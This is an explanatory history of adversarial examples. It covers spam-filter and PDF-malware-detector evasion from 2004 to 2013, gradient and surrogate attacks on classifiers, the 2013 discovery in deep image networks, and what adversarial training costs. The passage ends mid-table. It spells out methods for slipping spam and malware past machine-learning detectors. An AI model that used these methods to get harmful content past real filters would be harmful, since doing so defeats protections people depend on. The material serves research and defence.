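# Adversarial examples: their discovery, the fast attacks that followed, and what cheap attacks made possible

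## What adversarial examples are and how their cost is counted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the usual case, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives it a different label. Spammers do something similar when they misspell a few telltale words to get an email past a filter. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates security research on such tricks to 2004. Security researchers call them evasion attacks, meaning changes to an input at test time, after training has finished. The newer term, "adversarial examples", comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which reported the effect in deep image classifiers. The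 two terms are now used together, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines evasion attacks as those that modify test samples to create adversarial examples.

The amount of computation an attack takes has shaped much of the history of adversarial examples. A defender who wants to train a model against attacks has to attack every training image again in each round of training, which can mean millions of attacks. This is infeasible if each attack takes minutes, but if each takes a single gradient computation, it only roughly doubles the computation needed for training. However, attacks that take little computation tend to be weak, and a model that withstands a weak attack may still fail against a stronger one.

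### The classifier, its loss and its gradients

An image classifier takes a list of $n$ numbers, the pixel brightnesses, and returns a probability for each possible label. Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ is the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The predicted label $f(x)$ is the one with the highest probability.

The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on one example. The most common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A network that assigns it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that assigns it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. Training lowers the average loss over a large set of labelled images. For each small batch of images, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights slightly in the direction that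 reduces the loss. One pass through the whole set is an epoch.

Backpropagation computes a gradient by running the network forward once, storing the intermediate results, and then working backwards from the loss, layer by layer, with the chain rule. Changing each number in turn and measuring the effect on the loss would instead take $n+1$ evaluations of the network for $n$ numbers, or 3,073 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, gives the general result, under the name "cheap gradient principle", that computing the entire gradient takes only a constant multiple of the work of one evaluation, however many numbers there are. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts that multiple below six, and typically at two to three. Storing the intermediate results takes extra memory.

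For training, the backward computation can stop once it has a gradient for every weight. If it continues through the first layer to the pixels, it also gives the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss. The two gradients share most of their chain-rule terms, so one backpropagation can produce both, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that, when the two are computed separately, one takes about as much computation as the other. An attacker therefore uses the same method as someone training the network, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

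### Two ways to state the attack

One version of the attacker's problem asks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues wrote it this way, with $l$ for the wrong label they wanted and $r$ for the change:

$$\min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^n.$$

The second condition keeps every pixel within the legal range of brightness. The other version fixes a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ in advance and asks for the most damaging change that fits inside it:

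$$\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give two common ways to define a model's robustness: the average smallest distance to an error, or the average worst loss within a budget. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed, because a real attacker will use the whole budget to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Minimal perturbations are useful for studying how sensitive a model is, but for security testing Biggio and Roli prefer to fix the budget and then raise it step by step.

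In the budget version, raising the loss is not quite the same as causing an error. With ten labels and cross-entropy, a loss above 2.3 guarantees an error, because the correct label then has less than a tenth of the probability and some other label must have more. A loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct answer, because the correct label has more than half. Between those values, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Attackers maximise the loss anyway because it has a useful gradient, which the predicted label lacks.

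The choice of problem also affects how much computation an attack needs. To find a smallest change, Szegedy and colleagues had to solve a related optimisation problem repeatedly, adjusting the weight it gave to the size of the change. If the size of the change is limited in advance instead, an attacker can stop at any point and keep the best change so far, even after one gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), computes one gradient and adds $\varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$ to the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted region after each. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) sorts attacks into one-step methods, which compute a single gradient, and iterative methods, which compute many.

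### Measuring the size of a change

The double bars in both formulas stand for a norm, a rule that reduces a list of changes to one number. Suppose an attacker changes the brightnesses of a three-pixel grey image from (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.53, 0.16, 0.80). The changes are 0.03, −0.04 and 0.

- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign: 0.04.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2 + 0^2} = 0.05$.

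Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also use an L0 distance, which counts the altered pixels (two in this case). They add that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while an L2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5 on the same small colour images. Digital images usually store each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight of those levels. Changing all 3,072 numbers in such an image by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. But the L2 budget would allow one number to change by 0.5, about sixteen times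 the L-infinity budget. Neither budget's set of allowed changes contains the other's, so a robustness figure means little unless the norm is given with it.

A budget has to be small enough that the correct label stays correct. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and they use this to discount an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. Norms also have a deeper limitation, since a malware writer does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still works. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails such a well-defined test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones. That seems a fair reason to test with them, but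 passing does not show that a model is secure.

### The attacker's aim and knowledge

A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. In a gradient attack, a targeted attacker lowers the loss for the target label, and an untargeted attacker raises the loss for the correct label.

A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and so can compute input gradients directly. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. NIST also recognises grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the white-box case when testing a defence, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret.

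Hiding a model's internals from attackers gives it limited protection, because an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. This property is called transfer. An attacker can train a substitute model, use its gradients to make adversarial examples, and send them to the real target.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally it would cover every permitted change, but Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs still classified correctly. The result can only overestimate the exact figure. Suppose a model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly and an attack breaks 4,000 of those. Measured robust accuracy is 50%. If a stronger attack breaks 500 more, the same model's measured robust accuracy drops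 to 45%.

### The three datasets

Most of the experiments use one of three image collections, which differ enormously in how much computation they demand.

| Dataset | Images | Numbers per image | Labels | Typical L-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 training, 10,000 test | 784 (28 × 28, grey) | 10 handwritten digits | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | 3,072 (32 × 32, colour) | 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | 8/255 |
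| ImageNet | about 1.28 million training, 50,000 validation | 150,528 at 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 kinds of object | 4/255 |

Mądry and colleagues chose the MNIST budget, and the other two come from Croce and colleagues. The MNIST budget can be large because the images are nearly pure black and white. Researchers use MNIST for quick experiments, CIFAR-10 as the standard test of defences, and ImageNet to test whether a method still works at scale. Some surveys give a much higher image count for ImageNet. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), for example, list 14,197,122 images in *Adversarial Examples*, which is the size of the full database, not the 1,000-label set used in these experiments.

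### Counting passes

In adversarial training, the training program attacks each batch of images using the network's current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images or on a mixture of altered and original images. It has to repeat the attack for every batch because the weights have changed, and earlier adversarial examples may no longer fool the network. Mądry and colleagues express the aim as a min-max problem, in which training adjusts the weights to minimise the loss that the attack maximises, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses that definition.

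The natural unit of cost is the pass, one forward and one backward computation through the network. Ordinary training takes about one pass per batch. With a one-step attack it takes two, one for the input gradient and one for the weight update. An attack of $K$ steps takes $K$ passes, and the update adds one more:

$$\text{cost relative to ordinary training} \approx K + 1.$$

Shafahi and colleagues give this formula. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, describe multi-step training as $K$ times slower, which leaves out the update, although they too count one-step training as two ordinary epochs. The omission matters much more at one step than at forty. Batches that mix clean and attacked images need less computation. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) counts two passes for each attacked image and one for each clean image, so the half-and-half batches that Kurakin and colleagues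 used average 1.5 passes per image with a one-step attack.

A training run that ordinarily takes ten hours would take 20 hours with $K=1$. With $K=7$, the number of steps Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, it would take 80 hours, or more than three days. With $K=40$, their number for MNIST, it would take 410 hours, or about 17 days. MNIST networks are small enough that training one doesn't take that long, but the multiplier would be the same for a large network on ImageNet.

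These figures ignore overheads such as loading data and assume the same number of epochs throughout. They also treat all passes as equal, which is not quite right. Shafahi and colleagues report that training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes ordinarily and 5,418 with a seven-step attack, a factor of 6.9 where the formula predicts 8. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 labels, the factors were 2.5 for two steps (the formula predicts 3) and 6.4 for seven. Part of the gap probably comes from work that an attack step can skip. In each layer, the backward pass computes both the gradient to send to the layer below and the gradient for the layer's own weights, which take roughly equal work. An attack needs only the first. If each takes about as much computation as the forward pass, a seven-step attack should multiply the time by about 5.7, and both measured seven-step factors lie between that and 8. So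 $K+1$ is somewhat too high, but it is close enough for comparing methods.

Testing a model's robustness also takes computation. Wong and colleagues measured robust accuracy with a 50-step attack that restarted from 10 random points, which takes up to 500 passes per image. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that is up to five million passes, the same number as in 100 epochs of ordinary training. A one-step test of the same model would need 10,000 passes.

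## Evading spam filters and malware detectors, 2004 to 2013

In January 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, told a conference at MIT how he had got spam past it. POPFile learned from its owner's mail which words tend to appear in spam and which in legitimate messages. His first attack added random words to a short spam message, and *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In his second attack, each message carried a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it, so he could tell which messages had arrived. He trained a second filter on the words in those messages, and after sending 10,000 spams to a single user he had a small set of words that would get a spam through.

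Graham-Cumming considered this attack impractical because a user can end the feedback by switching off remote images. The words were also of little use against anyone else, so a spammer would have had to start again with each recipient. In *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list discussion from February 2004, one contributor guessed that "Berkshire" and "Marriott" had worked because Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott.

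### Why a few words are enough

Filters of this kind use a method called naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), show that such a filter amounts to a list of word weights and a threshold. The weight of a word is

$$w = \ln \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{spam})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{legitimate})},$$

which is positive for words that are more common in spam and negative for words that are more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total exceeds the threshold. Any classifier that compares a weighted sum with a threshold is linear.

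Suppose the threshold is zero, only the words present in a message count, and the filter has learned these invented figures:

| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of legitimate mail with it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 5% | 0.1% | +3.9 |
| cheap | 8% | 1% | +2.1 |
| free | 30% | 10% | +1.1 |
| meeting | 0.5% | 10% | −3.0 |
| thanks | 2% | 20% | −2.3 |
| attached | 1% | 8% | −2.1 |

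A message offering free, cheap pills scores 7.1, and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting", "thanks" and "attached", the score falls to −0.3 and the filter lets the message through with its sales pitch unchanged. If each added word had a weight of only −0.05, the spammer would need more than 140 of them to get the same result.

In a linear filter, a word contributes the same amount to the score whatever else the message contains. The derivative of the score with respect to each input is that input's weight, so the gradient is the same for every message. Once a spammer finds the words with the most negative weights, they can reuse them in other messages.

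A more accurate filter can be easier to fool in this way. Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on Hotmail messages that users had labelled, one with naive Bayes and one with maximum entropy, which chooses the weights jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail. When both were set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam, but it also relied on larger weights. On a scale where a shift of 1 gets the median blocked spam message through, its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes.

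### What the spammer needs to know

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assumed a spammer who knows everything about the filter. In its game, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam delivered and loses one point for each word added, so it is worth adding up to 20 words. The spammer looks for the set of changes that gets a message through while losing the fewest points. This problem is NP-hard in general, meaning no efficient exact method is known, but when every added word carries the same penalty, the spammer can add the most innocent-looking words first. The computation took less than five milliseconds per email.

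They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the unaltered spams and all 481 once the spammer had added words. Even a spammer who could only replace words with synonyms got 408 past the filter.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounts for the attack. For each incoming message, it estimates the total probability of all the spams that the spammer would have turned into that message. This cut the number of missed spams to 93 when the spammer added words, and to 164 when the spammer substituted synonyms. These figures only measure success against the attack that the filter was designed for, because the filter was given the spammer's strategy and the penalty for each change, while the spammer assumed an ordinary naive Bayes filter. When the two sides took turns adapting in the word-adding game, they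 never reached an equilibrium. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they stopped being signs of spam.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought it unrealistic to assume that a spammer has complete knowledge of the filter. Their spammer can only send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones it blocks. The spammer starts with a legitimate message and a spam message, and changes the legitimate one into the spam one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word, but only one gets through. The spammer can then add another word to the barely blocked version and learn from a single test whether that word gets it past the filter.

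Lowd and Meek's algorithm disguises a particular spam by starting from a message that passes the filter and making it more and more like the spam. Each step removes a difference between the two, or replaces two differences with one, as long as the message still passes. Lowd and Meek proved that the result never differs from the spam in more than twice the smallest possible number of changes, and in their experiments it never exceeded 1.5 times that number.

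| Words the spammer could try | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |

These medians exclude runs in which the spammer never found a starting pair, which made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy. Evading the more accurate filter took fewer changes, as expected from its larger weights.

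In their study of good-word attacks, Lowd and Meek found that a spammer with no feedback could still do fairly well by adding words that are common in public sources, such as news articles, but rare in spam. With the best source, 150 or fewer of these words got half of the blocked spam past either filter, while a spammer who could send test messages needed only 30. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers were already using many of them. Frequent retraining on recent mail was an effective defence in their preliminary tests.

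Barreno and colleagues published the first broad taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). They separated attacks that tamper with a model's training data, now known as poisoning, from attacks on a trained model, which include evasion. They also distinguished attackers who want to get harmful inputs past a system from those who want to cause so many errors that it becomes useless.

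### The hope placed in nonlinear detectors

By 2010 defenders could partly protect linear filters by spreading the weight more evenly over many words, so that a spammer had to change more of them. Biggio and Roli recall that the idea that nonlinear classifiers might be harder to evade was gaining popularity around the same time. In a nonlinear classifier the effect of one feature depends on the others, so no fixed list of good words works for every input.

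A common choice was the support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between two classes so as to leave the widest possible margin on each side. In its basic form an SVM is linear. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, it instead scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples, and the boundary can curve:

$$g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_i\|^2} + b.$$

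Here $x_i$ is a stored example, $y_i$ is +1 if the example is malicious and −1 if it is legitimate, and $\alpha_i$ is its weight, learned in training. The constant $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance, and $b$ shifts the threshold.

In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, Šrndić and Laskov (2013) used such an SVM to find malware in PDF files. A PDF is a tree of nested objects, and their detector checked which of 6,087 paths through that tree were present in a file. One path that suggested malware was /OpenAction/JS, which marks a script that runs when someone opens the document. In one experiment, the detector caught 38,163 of 38,207 malicious files and raised ten false alarms on about 90,000 benign files.

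Šrndić and Laskov then tried to evade the detector. They added innocent content to malicious files rather than deleting suspicious paths, because deleting a path can break the malware. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files. They said they had no rigorous explanation for this, but guessed that the RBF kernel hides the important features behind a transformation that is hard to invert.

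The test could not establish that. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple to fool a nonlinear one, so its failure left open what a better attack would do. Nor does an attacker need to invert the transformation. The gradient of the score shows which features to change, and for an RBF kernel it has a simple formula:

$$\nabla g(x) = -2\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_i\|^2} (x - x_i).$$

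A step against this gradient moves the file away from nearby malicious examples and towards nearby legitimate ones. Unlike a linear filter's gradient, it depends on the input, so the attacker has to recompute it as the file changes.

### The gradient attack of 2013

Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues (2013) used this idea to build an attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*.

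The attacker starts with a malicious input $x^0$ and wants to lower the classifier's score $g(x)$, which is positive for inputs it labels malicious and negative for those labeled legitimate. A score just below zero would evade the classifier, but a defender could undo that by adjusting the threshold slightly. The attacker therefore solves the fixed-budget version of the problem, making the score as low as possible while staying within a maximum distance $d_{\max}$ of $x^0$, using a distance measure that suits the application.

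Following the score alone can lead the attacker astray. Training constrains a classifier only where it has data, and far from any data the score may level off while still positive. A copy of the classifier that the attacker has trained is also least reliable there. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, which rewards inputs that lie close to known legitimate examples:

$$\min_x \; g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{legitimate}} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}.$$

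The sum estimates how densely legitimate examples cluster around $x$. The function $k$ is large when $x$ is near an example, $h$ sets how far each example's influence reaches, and $n$ is the number of legitimate examples. They called this the mimicry term. Its strength is set by $\lambda$, and $\lambda = 0$ removes it.

The attack then repeats a short loop:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole objective at the current input and scale it to length one.
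2. Take a small step in the opposite direction.
3. If the new input is farther than $d_{\max}$ from the original, project it back onto the boundary of the permitted region.
4. Stop when the objective no longer falls appreciably.

When features must be whole numbers, the attacker instead chooses the permitted change that best matches the gradient's direction. Apart from the mimicry term, the loop is projected gradient descent. Biggio and Roli point out that researchers working on deep networks later rediscovered it.

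Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the attack on MNIST, altering a handwritten 3 so that a linear SVM labelled it a 7. Each of 500 steps changed the image by a total of ten grey levels. Without mimicry, the final image looked only faintly like a 7, although the classifier reliably labelled it as one. Adding mimicry made the image look like a blend of the two digits.

In their main experiment, Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files, which they split at random into equal training and test sets five times. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe the objects in a file. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding one is easy because the format lets a user append a new version to an existing file. The attacker could therefore only raise the counts, and distance from the original was measured by the number of keywords added.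 The researchers allowed up to 50 additions and set each classifier to raise false alarms on 0.5% of benign files.

The attack almost always evaded the linear SVM after as few as five to ten additions. Because a linear classifier's gradient never changes, the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized, much as a spammer would keep using the best good word. SVMs with an RBF kernel resisted somewhat better but showed the same pattern, which undermined the idea that nonlinearity alone gives protection. The experiment did not measure how easily Šrndić and Laskov's own detector could be evaded, since that detector used different features and far more training data. Biggio and Roli report that Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack themselves and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

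#### Attacking through a surrogate

Biggio and colleagues also tested a grey-box attacker, who knew the features and the type of classifier but not its parameters or training data. This attacker collected 100 files, used the target classifier to label them, and trained a substitute, called a surrogate classifier, on those labels to supply the gradients.

The attack succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge. It used a hundred labels, far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands of queries in Lowd and Meek's experiments. The comparison is loose because Lowd and Meek's spammer started with just two messages and sought nearly the smallest possible change, while the PDF attacker had a realistic sample of files and could change a file as much as the limit allowed.

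#### Why neural networks looked safer

Biggio and colleagues also attacked small neural networks with one hidden layer. When the attack left out the mimicry term, these networks seemed much more robust than the SVMs, because the attack stalled after a few steps on most malicious files.

The attack stops when the network is nearly certain that a file is malicious, because a small step then barely changes the score. The network computes its output with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps the score to a value between 0 and 1 and is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. By the chain rule, every component of the gradient contains the factor $g(1-g)$, where $g$ is the output. This factor is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 and about 0.0001 at an output of 0.9999, or 2,500 times smaller. The hidden units also have sigmoids, which can flatten the gradient further.

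Because the mimicry term does not depend on the network's output, it could pull the file towards legitimate examples even where the score was flat, until the score began to fall. Biggio and colleagues evaded the networks far more often with this term, both with full knowledge of the target and through a surrogate. Against linear SVMs, the term made the attack less effective, because following the score's gradient alone already worked and mimicry pulled the file in a different direction. The networks had seemed robust largely because the attack lacked a usable gradient, a problem researchers later named gradient masking.

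### Who discovered adversarial examples?

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the subject began with Szegedy and colleagues' work on deep image classifiers, where many papers trace it. They have a good case, although both were authors of the rival 2013 paper. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) lists a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments and five consecutive workshops on artificial intelligence and security from 2008 to 2012. By the time Szegedy and colleagues published, Biggio's group had a gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, with a fixed limit on how far a sample could be changed and a projection step. The group had also shown that attacks on a surrogate model also work against the real target, and had suggested adding attack samples to the training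 set as a defence, while warning that this might increase false alarms. They credited a 2002 technique by Polina Golland for kernel classifiers as the inspiration for their gradient attack.

The digit experiment in the 2013 paper attacked a linear SVM, and nonlinear classifiers appear only in the PDF experiments. Biggio and Roli therefore overstate the result when they write that the paper contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST digits against nonlinear learning algorithms.

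Biggio's group wanted to find out whether an attacker could get past a security system, which required neither a deep network nor a change too small to see. Their neural networks had a single hidden layer and took about 100 keyword counts as input, and their changes to the digits were visible.

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what deep networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They expected to see an altered background or a different shape, but found changes that people could hardly see. Security researchers had already shown that an attacker could evade a classifier by following its gradient, but their results gave no reason to expect that an accurate image classifier would fail on a picture that looked unchanged.

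## The discovery in deep image classifiers, 2013

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, found his first adversarial examples in 2011 and set them aside for almost two years. In an undated Scale AI interview titled *Christian Szegedy*, he recalls planning a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks" but being too lazy to write it. Wojciech Zaremba then proposed a joint paper on odd properties of neural networks. Several contributors dropped out because their material wasn't interesting enough, so the paper became mostly about Szegedy's finding. Szegedy and colleagues posted it on 21 December 2013.

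Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, says in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper, and that his earliest written record of the work is an email from 2012. He considers the discovery concurrent with the gradient attack by Biggio's group.

### Why the result was a surprise

According to Chadha's course notes, *What are adversarial examples?* (2020), Szegedy used gradients to change a picture of one object until the network classified it as another, and the picture changed so little that anyone seeing it would first suspect a bug. The notes are second-hand, but they fit Biggio and Roli's account of an attempt to understand what networks had learned.

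The result contradicted the assumption that a network will correctly label pictures almost identical to ones it already gets right. Szegedy and colleagues point out that researchers had taken this for granted when they argued that many layers let a network do something harder, which is to recognise an object from a new viewpoint even when the new picture's pixel values are far from those of every training picture.

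The discovery also cast doubt on a growing practice in computer vision. A network's upper layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), researchers were increasingly treating the distance between two images' features as a measure of how different the images look to people. That measure can't be right in general if two images that look the same end up in different classes.

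The paper's other finding was about individual units, the separate numbers in a layer. Researchers had often found the images that most activated one unit, seen that they shared something, such as white flowers, and concluded that the unit detected it. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random combinations of units and got groups of images that looked just as coherent. The statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014, with slides titled *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. He thought both the original claim about single units and the paper's critique of it were weak, because people are very good at finding a common theme in random collections.

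### The L-BFGS attack

The attack looks for the change $r$ with the smallest L2 norm that gives an image a chosen wrong label $l$. Because the label itself supplies no gradient, Szegedy and colleagues replaced that requirement with a penalty:

$$\min_r \; c\,\|r\|_2 + L(\theta, x+r, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^n.$$

The second term is the loss for the target label $l$, and the constant $c$ sets the penalty for changing the image. If $c$ is very large, the optimiser changes almost nothing and the label stays correct. A tiny $c$ allows a large change even when it raises the network's confidence in $l$ only slightly. The smallest successful change comes from the largest $c$ at which the label still flips, so the attacker has to solve the problem for a series of $c$ values.

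The paper describes this as a search for the minimum $c$, which is backwards for the formula as written. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same mistake by raising $c$ until the attack succeeds. The wording would be right if the constant multiplied the loss instead, as it does in Tabacof and Valle's *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015).

Szegedy and colleagues used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to solve each problem. Plain gradient descent uses only the current gradient, which gives the downhill direction. L-BFGS also compares its last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it choose better steps. The L stands for "limited memory", because the algorithm stores only a few recent steps. A complete record of curvature for a 150,528-number image would have about 23 billion entries. "Box-constrained"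 means that the algorithm keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Because a neural network's loss is not convex, the result only approximates the smallest change.

#### Why it takes so many passes

To find the constant, Tabacof and Valle start with a very small value and double it until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halve the interval between the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked. Each value requires a full run of L-BFGS, with up to 150 iterations, and each iteration needs at least one pass through the network. Ten doublings and ten halvings could therefore take 3,000 passes for one image. The number is usually lower because, during the halvings, each run starts from the previous solution.

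In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed the attack on a laptop. It took more than 2 seconds per image against a small fully connected MNIST network and more than 50 seconds against one of their CIFAR-10 networks. FGSM, which uses one gradient, took 0.01 and 0.18 seconds on the same two networks. At 50 seconds per image, attacking all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once would have taken 29 days on that laptop.

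### What the attack did to the networks

Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of a change by its root-mean-square value, which is the L2 norm divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n is the number of pixel values and each value runs from 0 to 1. This "distortion" is a kind of average change per pixel, so it can be compared across images of different sizes.

Their best-known demonstration used AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They altered photographs of various things until AlexNet labelled every one an ostrich. Over 64 examples, the distortion averaged 0.0065, or about 1.7 brightness levels out of 255. The paper magnified the differences tenfold to make them visible, and the authors said they had picked the examples at random. They also attacked a network with about a billion weights, trained without labels on some ten million images from YouTube. They added a simple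 car detector on top of this network, and small changes to pictures of cars stopped it from recognising them.

On MNIST, they attacked six classifiers until accuracy on the training images fell to 0%, and recorded the average distortion this took.

| MNIST classifier | Ordinary test error | Distortion for 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, stronger weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
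| Linear, extreme weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features with a linear classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, made the linear classifiers harder to fool but also much less accurate. Lowd and Meek's spam filter with smaller weights had similarly been harder to evade.

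Fooling the linear classifier in the first row, which has no hidden layers, took about as large a change as fooling the networks with two, so the paper's figures gave little reason to blame depth. Yet Goodfellow and colleagues complained a year later that people often took the results for a flaw specific to deep networks, and Tabacof and Valle describe a research community divided over whether it was one. Shalizi also asked for someone to try the same thing on a support vector machine, which Biggio's group had already done.

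Random noise was far less harmful. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the adversarial distortion, to MNIST digits. People could hardly read the digits, but accuracy was still 51%. Shalizi concluded that the structure of the change mattered and not just its size. He understated the contrast, because his slides give the noise level as 0.1 instead of 1.

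Geometry explains part of the gap. A random change to 784 pixels typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any one chosen direction, since $\sqrt{784} = 28$. If a classifier is sensitive mainly to a few directions, nearly all of the noise lies along other directions, while the attack is concentrated in the sensitive ones.

### The first transfer measurements

An adversarial example might work only because of an accident of one network's training. To check this, Szegedy and colleagues tested the examples they had made for each of the six MNIST classifiers on the other five.

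Many of the resulting error rates look more impressive than they are, because the weaker classifiers already mislabelled many unaltered images. For instance, the linear classifier with extreme weight decay mislabelled 21.1% of the examples made for the network with two layers of 100 units, but it also mislabelled 21.2% of the original training images. The same examples did raise the error rate of the linear classifier with weak decay, from 6.7% to 28.9%.

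Adversarial examples made for the linear classifier with extreme decay transferred best to the two-layer networks. They caused error rates of 48.1% and 47% in networks that had made no errors on the original images. These examples also had the largest changes, at 0.14, but size alone doesn't explain the result, since random noise at 0.3 caused error rates of only 5% and 4.3%.

In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether transfer depended on shared training data. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves and trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B had layers of 123 and 456 units. All three mislabelled about 2% of the unaltered test images. The researchers then used the attack to alter test images, first by the minimum amount and then with the same changes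 enlarged to a distortion of 0.1.

| Test images altered to fool | Distortion | A's errors | B's errors | C's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
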